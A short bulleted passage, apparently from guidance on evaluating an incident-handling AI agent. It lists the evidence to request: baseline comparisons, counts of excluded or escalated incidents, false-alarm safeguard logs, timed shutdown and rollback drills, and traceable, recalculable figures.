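- The outcome of the same incidents with a fixed runbook and with no intervention.
- The number of incidents that the team excluded or the agent passed to a person.
- A log of every time a safeguard acted when nothing was wrong.
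- Timed drills of stopping the system and undoing its changes.
- The name of whoever produced each figure, and access to the original logs so that someone else can recalculate it.
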